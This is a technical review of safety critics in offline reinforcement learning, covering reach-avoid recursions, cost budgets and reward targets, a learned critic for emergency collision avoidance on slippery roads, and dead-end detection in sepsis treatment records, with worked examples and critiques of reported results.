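An avoid-only critic rates staying at a safe charging dock forever as at least as safe as anything else a robot could do. If h = −3 at the dock and the robot can stay there, the dock's safety value is −3, where lower values are safer. Waiting achieves this value, and no other action can improve on it because Q(s,a) = max{h(s), V(s′)} is never below h(s).

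Researchers have added a goal, a probability of reaching it, a second policy for leaving danger, a cost budget and a reward target to the safety value so that it reflects the task. Each addition changes what the dataset must contain.

### Deriving the reach-avoid recursion

The reach-avoid value looks for the best moment to count as having arrived. If that moment is now, the result is max{h(s), g(s)}. If it comes later, the present margin still counts and the rest is the same problem from the next state, so the result is max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}. The value is the smaller of the two. Both contain h(s), which can therefore move outside:

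V(s) = min{ max{h(s), g(s)}, max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)} } = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), min over a of V(s′) } }

This is the recursion of Hsu and colleagues. Suppose a delivery robot has to get from its dock to a shelf in a building with five places. It can wait anywhere except in the stairwell. From the dock it can enter the corridor, and from the corridor it can return to the dock, enter a storeroom or reach the shelf. The storeroom door locks behind it, and the only way out is down the stairs, where the robot falls and lands beside the shelf.

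| Place | h | g | Avoid-only value | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | −3 | 4 | −3 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Corridor | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shelf | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stairwell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Storeroom | −2 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The computation starts from max{h, g}, the value if the robot cannot move, and each round allows one more move. In round 1 the corridor's value becomes negative because the shelf is one move away. In round 2 the dock's value becomes −0.5, which is set by the narrow corridor on the route. The storeroom's value settles at 1 because the robot can stay there safely but can only reach the shelf by falling. The avoid-only critic assigns the storeroom a safer value than the corridor.

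### Recorded arrivals, and trips joined from pieces

Suppose the log shows the robot waiting in every safe place and patrolling between the dock and the corridor. An avoid-only critic that uses only recorded actions classifies all of these places correctly. A reach-avoid critic gives both the dock and the corridor a value of 2 and rejects them, because no record shows the robot arriving at the shelf.

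No single recording has to cover the whole delivery. If one trip goes from the dock to the corridor and back, and another starts in the corridor and ends at the shelf, the recursion joins them. But the two corridor states must be the same. If the first robot entered at high speed and the second was almost stationary, the joined trip may be impossible. If the state description leaves out speed, the recursion would join them anyway and cause an unsafe approval.

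Arrivals at the goal also have to be common enough in the data for an expectile fit to work. Suppose 95 per cent of the robots in the corridor turned into the storeroom and 5 per cent went to the shelf. For an avoid-only critic, both actions have Q = −0.5 and the corridor is safe. For a reach-avoid critic, turning into the storeroom has Q = 1, and an expectile of 0.9 puts the corridor's value at 0.52. The critic rejects the corridor, even though the log contains the right action, because harmless detours now count against a state much as crashes do.

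### The probability of arriving

With random disturbances, a robot may reach its goal on most attempts and fail on a few. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, learn the probability that a system reaches its goal before it enters the failure set. Here a high value is good. For each recorded step from x to x′, the training target for V(x) is

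- 0 if x is in the failure set
- 1 if x is in the goal
- V(x′) otherwise

Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the state that followed it. These updates average over many records, so the estimates approach the true probability without a model of the wind or other disturbances.

The method evaluates one given policy and cannot search for a better one, because the target has no minimum over actions and the stored pairs do not include the action. Fontanari and colleagues collect the pairs by running that policy in a simulator from random starting states and stopping each run at the goal or at a failure. Training begins afterwards and uses only the stored pairs.

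That makes the training offline but not the data collection. On a fixed log, the same training would only estimate how often the recorded operators succeed.

The method also assumes that every run eventually ends at the goal or in failure. If a robot waits at its dock forever, the target is V = V, which any number satisfies. The method has no discount to rule out the wrong solutions.

In a one-variable example, the strongest disturbance is four times as strong as the control. Under a worst-case analysis, the system can never reach the goal from outside it, because the disturbance could always push the other way. But the disturbance is random and rarely that strong, and according to the probabilistic value, the policy succeeds with high probability from many states.

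Fontanari and colleagues then compared their value with LCRL, a worst-case reach-avoid method, on two simulated systems with 12 state variables each: a drone that overtakes another on the way to a gate, and a one-legged hopper that must travel forward without falling. As a reference, they ran the policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states and checked whether it succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. On the drone task, their probabilistic value approved fewer bad states than LCRL, unless they tightened LCRL's threshold until its false alarms exceeded 6 per cent. On the hopper, the probabilistic value had almost no false alarms, and LCRL's median rate of unsafe approvals was about 4 per cent higher. Their method took eight and a half hours to collect data and train on the hopper, compared with six minutes for LCRL.

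They also removed the goal, so that the target was 0 at a failure and V(x′) everywhere else. The network then rejected every state, including the 24 per cent of test states from which the hopper was safe. The avoid-only critic that approves standing still makes the opposite error, because a margin gives every acceptable state a negative number. Here the only fixed label is 0, so a value of 0 everywhere satisfies the recursion.

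Finally, they used the value as a filter. A fast policy controls the hopper until a more careful policy's predicted chance of success from the next state falls below 99 per cent, and then the careful policy takes over. With the disturbances used in training, the hopper succeeded in 97.2 per cent of runs with the filter and 90.8 per cent without it. Fontanari and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 99 per cent to the fast policy reaching states unlike those in the training data. Such a mismatch can therefore occur even when the developer has a simulator and chooses the data.

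### A second policy for leaving danger

*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that handles the goal and the danger in separate networks. A robot arm has to move its hand or an object past an obstacle to a goal that changes from episode to episode. One policy heads for the goal and another gets the arm away from the obstacle. A cost critic estimates the danger ahead, and that estimate determines which policy acts.

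Few recorded trajectories reach their goal when every episode has a different one. Training for the goal policy therefore relabels the goals. If an arm tried to push a block to one place but left it in another, training treats the second place as the goal. Almost any trajectory can then serve as a successful example, but the method relabels only those that do not end in the unsafe area.

The recovery policy learns from a much smaller dataset. According to the paper's introduction, the method filters out unsafe trajectories, but the method section describes a different filter. It first removes every trajectory that never reached its goal, which discards most of the random behaviour, and then removes the successful trajectories with no cost. The remaining trajectories entered the unsafe area and still reached the goal, so they contain examples of getting out. Training also sets the cost of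 the last unsafe step to zero, so that the action that leaves the unsafe area carries no penalty.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with two million recorded steps each, using different mixtures of expert and random behaviour. It succeeded in 73 per cent of episodes on average, with an average cost of 1.22 against a limit of 1.5. The four other methods each averaged at most 65 per cent success and a cost of at least 2.05. On the sliding task, a method without safety constraints reached the goal more often than theirs for three of the four mixtures.

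In a separate simulation of a pushing task, the success rate was 97 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the goal-reaching method on which the goal policy is based. The average cost was 0.98, compared with 1.49. The paper also shows the trained policy pushing an object around an obstacle on a real arm without further training, but reports no success rate for this test.

The claim that the method reaches goals without violations is too strong, since an average cost of 1.22 means violations still occur. The switching rule is also unclear from the printed formulas. The recovery policy takes over when the cost critic's estimate exceeds the cost limit, but that estimate is a discounted probability of a violation, which cannot exceed 1. With a limit of 1.5, the recovery policy would never take over, so the experiments presumably used a lower threshold.

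### A cost budget as part of the state

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, return to the limit on total cost and add the remaining budget δ to the state. Let V_C(s) be the lowest expected discounted total cost that any policy can achieve from s, and let Q_C(s,a) be the same quantity when the first action is a. A state is feasible if V_C(s) ≤ δ, and an action is admissible if Q_C(s,a) ≤ δ. If a ship's lowest achievable cost is 3, its state is feasible with a budget of 5 but infeasible with a budget of 2.

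After each step the program updates the budget. If outcomes are certain, it subtracts the cost c just incurred and divides by the discount:

δ′ = (δ − c) / γ

Dividing by γ compensates for the discount, which makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 5 becomes (5 − 1)/0.99 ≈ 4.04 after a cost of 1. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that in a deterministic system, a policy stays within the limit exactly when it takes only admissible actions.

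This fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an action costs nothing and leads nine times in ten to a state with V_C = 0 and otherwise to a state with V_C = 10. Ignoring the discount, Q_C is 1, so the action is admissible with a budget of 2. After the unlucky outcome, the budget is still 2 but the lowest achievable cost is 10, and no action is admissible. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a soft update:

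δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s,a)) / γ

In the example, the budget becomes 1 after the lucky outcome and 11 after the unlucky one, which averages 2. The system always has an admissible action, and the expected total cost provably stays within the original limit. This guarantee still covers only the average, and bad luck raises the budget. The method sets the initial budget in the same way, so a ship that starts in crowded water gets a larger budget than one that starts in open sea.

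For offline training, Brahmanage and Kumar first learn V_C and Q_C with an expectile fit to recorded actions, ignoring reward. They then give each recorded transition a random budget, drawn between Q_C(s,a) and the largest possible cost, and compute the next budget from the update. An ordinary offline method learns to maximise reward from these extended records. Every transition is used, but those with a high Q_C appear only with large budgets, and small budgets are rare. For example, if each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100, and an action with Q_C = 2 gets a budget below 10 in only about 8 per cent of draws.

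The theorem applies to policies that take only admissible actions, but training does not force the learned policy to do so. Brahmanage and Kumar rely on the policy staying close to the extended records, all of which are admissible according to the learned critic, and report that they needed no further penalty. In a small grid world where they could compute the best policy exactly, their method stayed within the limit and lost little reward.

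They also tested it on all 38 DSRL tasks, with three cost limits per task. Each pair of numbers below is the average reward and normalised cost. CAPS is another method that adapts to different cost limits without retraining.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-conditioned | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
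| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |

The budget-conditioned method stays within the limit on average on every task, and on 16 of the 38 tasks it earns the highest reward of the methods that also do so. Its lead over CAPS is small outside MetaDrive. It uses more than half of the permitted cost, as expected of a method with a budget, so it does not match FISOR or monotone viability learning in avoiding violations. Some evaluations went well over the limit. On PointButton1, the normalised cost averages 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, which would be impossible if every result were below the limit of 1.

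The same paper applies the method to two years of recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The learned policy steers one ship while the others replay their recorded courses, and it incurs a cost when it comes within 555 metres of another vessel. The real captains came that close in 30 per cent of the test scenes. The learned policy did so in 26 per cent and reached its destination in 88 per cent. CAPS came that close in 23 per cent and arrived in 73 per cent, while LSPC came that close in 17 per cent and arrived in 23 per cent. With 300 test episodes, the four-point gap between the captains and the policy could be due to chance. The replayed ships also do not react to the policy's ship, whereas a real ship might give way or turn towards the new course.

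### A reward target as part of the state

Methods like FISOR use one critic to determine which states are safe and another to rank actions by reward. *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) combines both in one value, V(s,z), where z is a target for total reward. A policy's score is the larger of its shortfall from z and its worst future safety margin, and V(s,z) is the lowest score over all policies. It is at or below zero only if some policy earns at least z without ever entering the failure set.

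Suppose a courier drone can take a short route that earns 10 but passes through the failure set, where h = 1, or a long route that earns 6 with a worst margin of −1. Ignoring discounts, the values for three targets are:

| Target z | Short route | Long route | V(s,z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | max{−5, 1} = 1 | max{−1, −1} = −1 | −1 |
| 6 | max{−4, 1} = 1 | max{0, −1} = 0 | 0 |
| 8 | max{−2, 1} = 1 | max{2, −1} = 2 | 1 |

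The highest target with a value at or below zero is 6, which is the best reward the drone can earn safely. Since raising the target never lowers the value, a program can find that target by repeatedly halving the range of targets.

The target changes along the way, because reward already earned no longer has to be earned. With r the reward at the current step, the update has the same form as that for the cost budget:

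z′ = (z − r) / γ

V(s,z) = max{ h(s), γ × min over a of V(s′,z′) }

Tayal and colleagues found that a network trained on this recursion alone largely ignores z and learns the avoid-only value. They attribute this to the weak influence of z on the training target. A more basic reason is that the avoid-only value, which does not depend on z, also solves the recursion exactly. The recursion itself does not compare the reward target with the reward that the system can earn.

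They add a second requirement. They learn two more values, the best reward R(s) without regard to safety and the avoid-only safety value V_s(s), and penalise the network whenever V(s,z) falls below max{z − R(s), V_s(s)}. For the drone with z = 8, this bound alone is too optimistic at the start, because the short route meets the target and the long route is safe. One step later the routes have separated, and the short route has a positive safety value while the long route has a positive shortfall. The recursion therefore passes a positive value back to the start, and the target is rejected.

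The discount makes the exact value 0 for every achievable target, as in El-Hajj and colleagues' recursion, so a small network error can make an unachievable target look achievable. Tayal and colleagues attribute the remaining violations in their experiments to such errors in places near the boundary where the log has little data.

For each state, the policy learns to choose actions with a low Q at the highest achievable target, while staying close to the recorded actions. If no target is achievable, training uses the lowest target, and the policy tries to recover. To test how much the combined value contributes, Tayal and colleagues trained a policy the same way with FISOR's safety value instead. The figures are reward and normalised cost, averaged over five training runs.

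| Task | EpiFlow | FISOR's value, same policy training | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.86 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 0.77 / 0.00 |
| Ant velocity | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.00 |
| Hopper velocity | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.16 |
| CarButton1 | −0.14 / 0.07 | −0.23 / 0.33 | −0.27 / 0.44 |
| CarPush1 | 0.22 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.10 / 0.24 |

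The combined value accounts for roughly half or more of the gain in reward over FISOR on these tasks. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, EpiFlow had the highest reward among the methods that had no violations in testing.

The comparison with FISOR is less certain than it appears in the table. On AntRun, Tayal and colleagues report a reward of 0.16 for FISOR and 0.33 for EpiFlow, but Zheng and colleagues' own figure for FISOR is 0.45 at a cost of 0.03. On the hopper, EpiFlow's reward of 0.15 is about equal to FISOR's original 0.14 and far below FOCAL's 0.83. Different starting states may explain part of this, since EpiFlow's tests use 500 starting states sampled from the safe ones. The comparison between versions with the same policy training is better evidence, because they also share the data, the tests and most of the code.

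EpiFlow also assumes deterministic dynamics. A robust version would need the worst state that could follow each action, but a log records only the state that actually followed.

### How much more the log must show

A cost budget or reward target adds a variable to the state. The log does not have to contain this variable, because the program computes it from recorded costs or rewards and can attach any budget or target to any transition. The choice of budget or target does affect how hard it is to find enough recorded actions that qualify.

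Suppose that in some state 60 per cent of the recorded actions keep the system safe, 30 per cent also lead to the goal, and 5 per cent do so fast enough to earn a high reward target. With an expectile of 0.9 and margins of −1 and +1, about one action in ten must qualify for the critic to classify the state as feasible. The state is therefore feasible for safety and for the goal, but not for the high target. EpiFlow can still use a lower target, so its requirement tightens gradually as the target rises, while a goal is either reachable from the log or not. A cost budget loosens the requirement. If another 15 per cent of the actions lead to brief violations that fit within the budget, 75 per cent qualify.

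For the delivery robot, the smallest log that lets each method approve the dock, or act as intended there, is as follows.

| What the method adds | Smallest log for the dock |
|---|---|
| Nothing (avoid only) | One record of waiting at the dock |
| A goal | Dock to corridor and corridor to shelf, possibly from separate trips |
| A 99% chance of arriving | About 300 trips without a failure, all by the policy in question |
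| A recovery policy | Ordinary trips, plus one that entered danger and still arrived |
| A cost budget | A rewarding route that fits the budget, with the costs after any violation |
| A reward target | A safe route that earns the target, possibly from separate trips |

The figure of 300 comes from the 3/n rule for events that have not yet occurred. It makes the probability by far the most demanding addition in the table. The probability is also the only addition whose requirement a developer cannot meet by joining pieces from different operators.

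The recovery policy and the cost budget depend on records of violations, which careful operators do not produce. If a log contained completed deliveries but no accidents, the recovery dataset in Cao and colleagues' method would be empty. The budget would also have no effect, because every recorded action would have zero future cost and so be allowed under any budget.

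## Emergency collision avoidance: a dataset designed around the danger

Researchers can deliberately record the violations that are missing from careful operators' data. For *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had five professional test drivers avoid an obstacle on a straight road in more than 300 runs. They trained a safety critic on the recordings, then used it to teach a car to swerve on a slippery surface.

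### The state, the actions and the margin

The critic's state has six variables: the car's forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis), and the obstacle's distance ahead, sideways offset and heading relative to the car. Each action consists of a front steering angle and a driving or braking torque.

The margin combines two dangers. For collisions, Jiang and colleagues model the car and the obstacle as rectangles 5 metres long and 3 metres wide. They measure the overlap along the direction of each side and take the smallest value, because a negative overlap, or gap, in any direction means the rectangles do not touch. If the car is directly behind the obstacle with 40 metres between their centres, the overlap is 5 − 40 = −35 lengthwise and 3 sideways, so the margin is −35.

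The other danger is a spin. The stability margin is positive when a small sideways slip would grow instead of dying out, which happens when the rear tyres lose grip before the front ones. If the front tyres lose grip first, the car slides straight on and the stability margin stays negative, so only the collision margin reflects the danger.

After scaling both margins to a similar size, Jiang and colleagues combine them with a smooth maximum:

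h = (1/κ) ln( exp(κ h_collision) + exp(κ h_stability) )

This always exceeds the larger of the two, by at most 0.69/κ, so it can mark a state that barely meets both limits as a violation, but never the reverse.

### What 300 runs cover

The drivers varied the starting speed, the distance to the obstacle and the limits on the controls. Mirroring and randomly shifting the recordings brought the dataset to about 4.4 million transitions, and about 35 per cent of the trajectories include a collision. Most of the transitions must be altered copies, because an avoidance manoeuvre takes only seconds and the dataset has nearly 15,000 transitions per run.

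The copies are valid because a stationary obstacle has no effect on the tyres. A recorded swerve would have been the same with the obstacle two metres nearer, so moving the obstacle in the data can turn a near miss into a collision without a real crash. Mirroring turns left swerves into right ones, which adds the kind of outside knowledge that was missing from Nakamura and colleagues' critic when its data had no right turns. But copying adds no new tyre behaviour, so everything the critic learns about a car at the limit of its grip comes from the original runs.

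The state omits road friction, which can determine whether a car is able to avoid the obstacle. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, typical of packed snow, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 38 metres to stop. If it steers instead, it must move 3 metres sideways, which takes about 1.4 seconds and 21 metres of road. (These estimates treat the car as a point that can use all its grip at once.) With a coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, it needs about 14 metres to stop or 13 metres to steer around the obstacle. A car 17 metres from the obstacle can therefore avoid it on the dry road but not on the slippery one, although all six state variables are the same.

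Jiang and colleagues show the critic's safe region for a friction coefficient of 0.3 but do not state the friction in the original recordings. Their method is similar to that of *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (2025), which also learned a critic from recorded avoidance manoeuvres. That paper's car tests had a friction coefficient of 0.75 to 0.9, so its critic would presumably classify as safe many states from which failure is unavoidable on ice.

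### Weighting the boundary

The method trains FISOR's pair of networks with the discounted recursion (γ = 0.99) and a reversed expectile fit over recorded actions. The expectile is 0.8 instead of 0.9, so if safe and unsafe actions have equal and opposite values, at least a fifth of the recorded actions must be safe before the critic classifies a state as safe. The recursion is defined with the worst possible disturbance at each step, but the training target uses only the recorded next state.

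What Jiang and colleagues add is a weight for each record:

w = 1 / (|V(s)| + ε)

V(s) is the network's current estimate, and ε is a small number that keeps the weight finite. The weight concentrates training on states near the boundary, because a moderate error can misclassify only those states.

For example, suppose that ε = 0.1 and that 5 per cent of the records lie exactly on the estimated boundary.

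| Records | Estimated V | Share of records | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from danger | −1.9 | 80% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Closer | −0.4 | 15% | 2 | 25% |
| On the boundary | 0 | 5% | 10 | 42% |

The boundary records now have more influence than the 80 per cent recorded far from danger. With ε = 0.01, the boundary records' share would be 86 per cent, so the weighting depends heavily on ε, which Jiang and colleagues do not report.

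The weight depends only on the state, so it does not change which value fits any single state best. When the network cannot fit all states at once, the weight shifts the error away from the boundary. It cannot correct a bias in the target, such as the bias from discounting.

### When the early boundary is wrong

Suppose that failure is unavoidable from a state whose true value is 0.1, but the half-trained network estimates −1.9. The state then gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 5, and training concentrates on a boundary in the wrong place.

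If the log contains the crash that follows, training corrects the error. At the moment of collision h is positive, and the target is at least h whatever the network estimates for later states. The estimate at the collision rises, slowly at first and then faster as it nears zero and its weight grows. The correction then passes back to earlier states. Jiang and colleagues trained for 8 million rounds with 4,096 records each, or about 7,400 passes through the data, which is plenty for this. If the log contains no crash from such states, nothing corrects the false boundary, and the weighting keeps refining it. The collisions in the dataset therefore make the weighting reasonably safe to use.

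Two other methods avoid relying on the network's own estimate, but both need equations of motion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) takes its weights from a numerically solved value, and *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses optimal-control theory to generate trajectories that barely stay safe.

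*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples around the network's own boundary. Because the network's estimate can label an unsafe state safe, the method computes a second estimate by simulating the system for several steps, then trains on the more pessimistic of the two. On a simulated drone, 0.06 per cent of the states it labelled safe led to failure, compared with 1.41 per cent for the best competing method. On a system with 40 variables, its rate was 3.04 per cent and the best competitor's was 0.25 per cent. Yet that competitor drew a boundary with the wrong number of curves in 72 per cent of the two-dimensional slices checked, against 27 per cent for *Contract2Reach*. An overall error rate can hide a badly misshapen boundary because so few states lie near it.

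### From critic to driving policy

Jiang and colleagues do not use the critic to check actions while the car drives. They turn it into a training cost:

cost = V(s) / ε_V, but at least 0 and at most 1

A second constant, ε_V, sets how quickly the cost rises. The critic is trained offline, but the policy then learns by trial and error in a simulator, with a limit of 1 on its expected discounted total cost. This puts the worst-margin value inside a total-cost constraint, which allows, for instance, about ten steps at a cost of 0.1.

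The policy only steers, while a separate controller holds the speed. But the critic learned from drivers who could also brake, so it can rate a state as safe even when only braking would prevent a collision. By the point-car estimate, at speeds below about 8 metres per second on this surface, braking can still prevent a collision after it is too late to steer, but not at higher speeds, so the mismatch matters mainly at low speeds.

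In the simulated test, a stationary obstacle is 40 metres ahead on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The car has to pass it and reach a target at 80 metres without leaving the road or turning too far. One alternative uses the current margin h instead of V in the cost, which penalizes the policy only once a violation has occurred. Another keeps V but uses a simpler rule to adjust the weight on the cost. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

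| Method | No collision | Reached the target | Highest V | Mean steering angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 |
| Present margin instead of V | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 |
| Simpler cost adjustment | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 |

None of the methods hit the obstacle, so the safety value made no measurable difference to collisions. Its benefit appears afterwards, when the car has to recover, but the evidence for this is thin. If each seed was one run, the full method succeeded in all ten runs and the version without V in seven. If the two were equally good, three failures in 20 runs would all fall on the version without V about one time in ten. Ten successes in ten runs are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

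### On the test track

Jiang and colleagues then ran the policy on a production car at about 15 metres per second, on a surface with a friction coefficient of about 0.3 and with electronic stability control off. They compared the policy with a controller that plans and follows a collision-free path.

| Measure | Learned policy | Path planner |
|---|---|---|
| Peak sideways speed (m/s) | 0.67 | 1.24 |
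| Peak yaw rate (degrees per second) | 15.5 | 32.1 |
| Peak steering angle (degrees) | 4.96 | 11.25 |
| Worst collision margin (m) | −1.148 | −1.039 |
| Highest V | −0.031 | −0.022 |

The learned policy was clearly smoother, but both cars avoided the obstacle, and their clearances differed by 11 centimetres. The results are from a single comparison, with no count of repeated runs. The difference in V is hard to interpret because nobody measured the critic's error, which could easily exceed 0.009. The policy was also trained with the same critic used to evaluate it.

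If the obstacle was 40 metres away, as in the simulation, the car started with a gap of 35 metres. It could not have stopped in that distance, but it could travel about 14 metres, for nearly a second, before it had to swerve. The earlier shared-control study includes a harder test where the system intervened at V = −1, when a crash was nearly inevitable. With two drivers, its method had no collisions, while the baseline scraped the obstacle once. Starting so close to the boundary is a better way to test whether the boundary is in the right place, although two drivers are very few.

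### No exact reference

Jiang and colleagues plot slices of the critic's approved region at 10, 12 and 15 metres per second. The rejected area grows longer with speed, as it should. They do not compare the critic with an exact solver, and the plots check the shape of the boundary but do not measure the rate of false alarms or unsafe approvals.

An exact solution would require a lot of computation. For another vehicle model with six variables, *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports a computation of over 115 hours on a coarse grid, and the resulting controller still crashed because the grid was too coarse. A partial check would take little extra work, because Jiang and colleagues already had a simulator. If some simulated manoeuvre from a rejected state avoids both collision and spin, the rejection is a false alarm, at least in the simulator.

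The discount deserves such a check. Jiang and colleagues do not report the time between records. If it was 10 milliseconds, a car driving straight at the obstacle at 15 metres per second gets 15 centimetres closer at each step. From 10 metres away, it can no longer avoid a crash on the slippery road, but the discounted recursion gives that path a value of about −1.3 (in metres, using the collision margin alone), so an exactly fitted critic would approve the state. With records 100 milliseconds apart, the same path would have a value of about +2.4, so the sampling interval alone can determine whether the critic detects this crash.

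### Why ordinary driving logs are different

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that the SHRP2 study recorded only hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes in thousands of vehicle-hours of ordinary people driving. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes collisions and near misses as extremely rare in real driving logs and warns that models fitted to normal driving can fail in rare interactions.

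Boundary weighting cannot make up for this. Suppose that one record in a million lies near the boundary. With the weights of 10 and 0.5 from the example, its share of the total weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 per cent. Such a record would appear in about one in 244 batches of 4,096 records. These records would also come mostly from drivers who avoided a collision, so the critic would have little data from the other side of the boundary.

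Some researchers generate the dangerous scenes that recordings lack. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns ordinary recordings into realistic dangerous scenes with examples of how to avoid the collision. Training on them reduced one driving system's collision rate in a separate simulated test from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent. Training a safety critic on such scenes carries the same risk as training it on a world model's predictions, because the generator supplies the next state. *Simulating the Unseen* proposes adding near misses that a model rates as likely crashes. Like boundary weighting, this approach is weak when the model is wrong about where the danger lies.

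The track tests also left out most of what makes traffic difficult. The obstacle never moved, the road was straight, and no other driver reacted to the swerve. Jiang and colleagues list moving obstacles, interacting traffic and changing friction as future work. Driving methods can also be tested on recorded traffic. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) evaluates one on 60 recorded encounters with cyclists that were not used in training. Even if a method avoided a collision in all 60, its true collision rate could still be about 5 per cent, and a recorded cyclist cannot brake or swerve in response to the car.

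## Sepsis treatment records: finding the states from which patients could not be saved

Jiang and colleagues could ask drivers to steer towards an obstacle, but a critic for intensive care has to learn from records of ordinary treatment. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, trained such a critic for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide, according to *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a benchmark built from hospital data. Fatemi and colleagues look for the states from which no treatment could prevent death, and the treatments that lead to them.

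### Dead-ends and two critics

A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die with probability 1, whatever treatment follows. A rescue state is one from which the right treatment leads to recovery with probability 1. Rescue states make up the viable set in the strict sense for random dynamics. In all other states, the patient may either recover or die, even with the best care.

Fatemi and colleagues train two critics on the same records, without a discount. The death critic Q_D gets a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its values lie between −1 and 0. The recovery critic Q_R gets +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so its values lie between 0 and 1. Each critic estimates the highest total reward that later treatment could achieve, so −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s, and Q_R(s,a) is the highest achievable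 probability of recovery. A state is a dead-end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

The death risk −Q_D follows the recursion for a safety critic whose margin is 1 at death and 0 elsewhere, averaged over possible next states. Without a discount, an exact critic would not rate a doomed patient's state as safe, whereas a discounted critic rates the train as safe.

If every stay ends in death or recovery, Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, and exact critics would always agree. But the two networks are trained separately and make different errors, so Fatemi and colleagues raise a flag only when both indicate danger.

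### How often a treatment may be chosen

Fatemi and colleagues do not try to find the best treatment, because that would require knowing the outcomes of treatments that nobody gave. They limit how often a policy may choose a bad one. Let P_D(s,a) be the probability that treatment a leads to a dead-end, and F_D(s,a) the probability that the patient dies at the next step. Their security condition is

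π(s,a) ≤ 1 − λ whenever P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) ≥ λ

where π(s,a) is how often the policy chooses a in state s. If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end at least 80 per cent of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time.

P_D is unknown because nobody has a list of the dead-ends. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy meets the condition for every λ if it obeys

π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

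Suppose a dose leads to a dead-end in 50 per cent of cases, to immediate death in 10 per cent, and to later death despite the best care in another 10 per cent. Then −Q_D is 0.7 and the policy may choose the dose at most 30 per cent of the time, whereas the security condition alone would allow 40 per cent. The critic's limit is never looser, because −Q_D adds the probability of such later deaths to the two probabilities in the condition.

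The limit is weak as a rule for choosing treatments. If one treatment has a death risk of 10 per cent and another 40 per cent, the limit still lets a policy give the riskier one 60 per cent of the time, which raises the average risk to 28 per cent. For very ill patients, the limits can be impossible to meet. If all 25 treatments have a risk of 98 per cent, the limits add up to only 50 per cent, but the doctor must always choose one, even if that means giving no drug.

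### The hospital data and the patient's state

The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Fatemi and colleagues selected 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. The researchers averaged each of 44 variables, such as blood pressure and blood test results, over four-hour steps. A recorded stay lasts at most 72 hours, or 18 steps.

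The treatments are intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each has five dose levels, giving 25 combinations. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also uses sepsis records from MIMIC-III, describes the levels as no dose and four ranges that divide the recorded doses into quarters.

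It is hard to tell from one set of measurements whether a patient is improving, so a recurrent network takes each new set, along with the last treatment, and updates a summary of 64 numbers. The network is trained to make this summary useful for predicting the next measurements. The critics receive only the summary, so they cannot use anything a doctor noticed that is not in the 44 variables.

Training overestimates values because it computes its targets from the best value among all 25 treatments in the next state, including ones that no doctor gave to similar patients. Fatemi and colleagues use neither a penalty nor in-sample learning to counter this, and they acknowledge that overestimated values lead to missed dangers.

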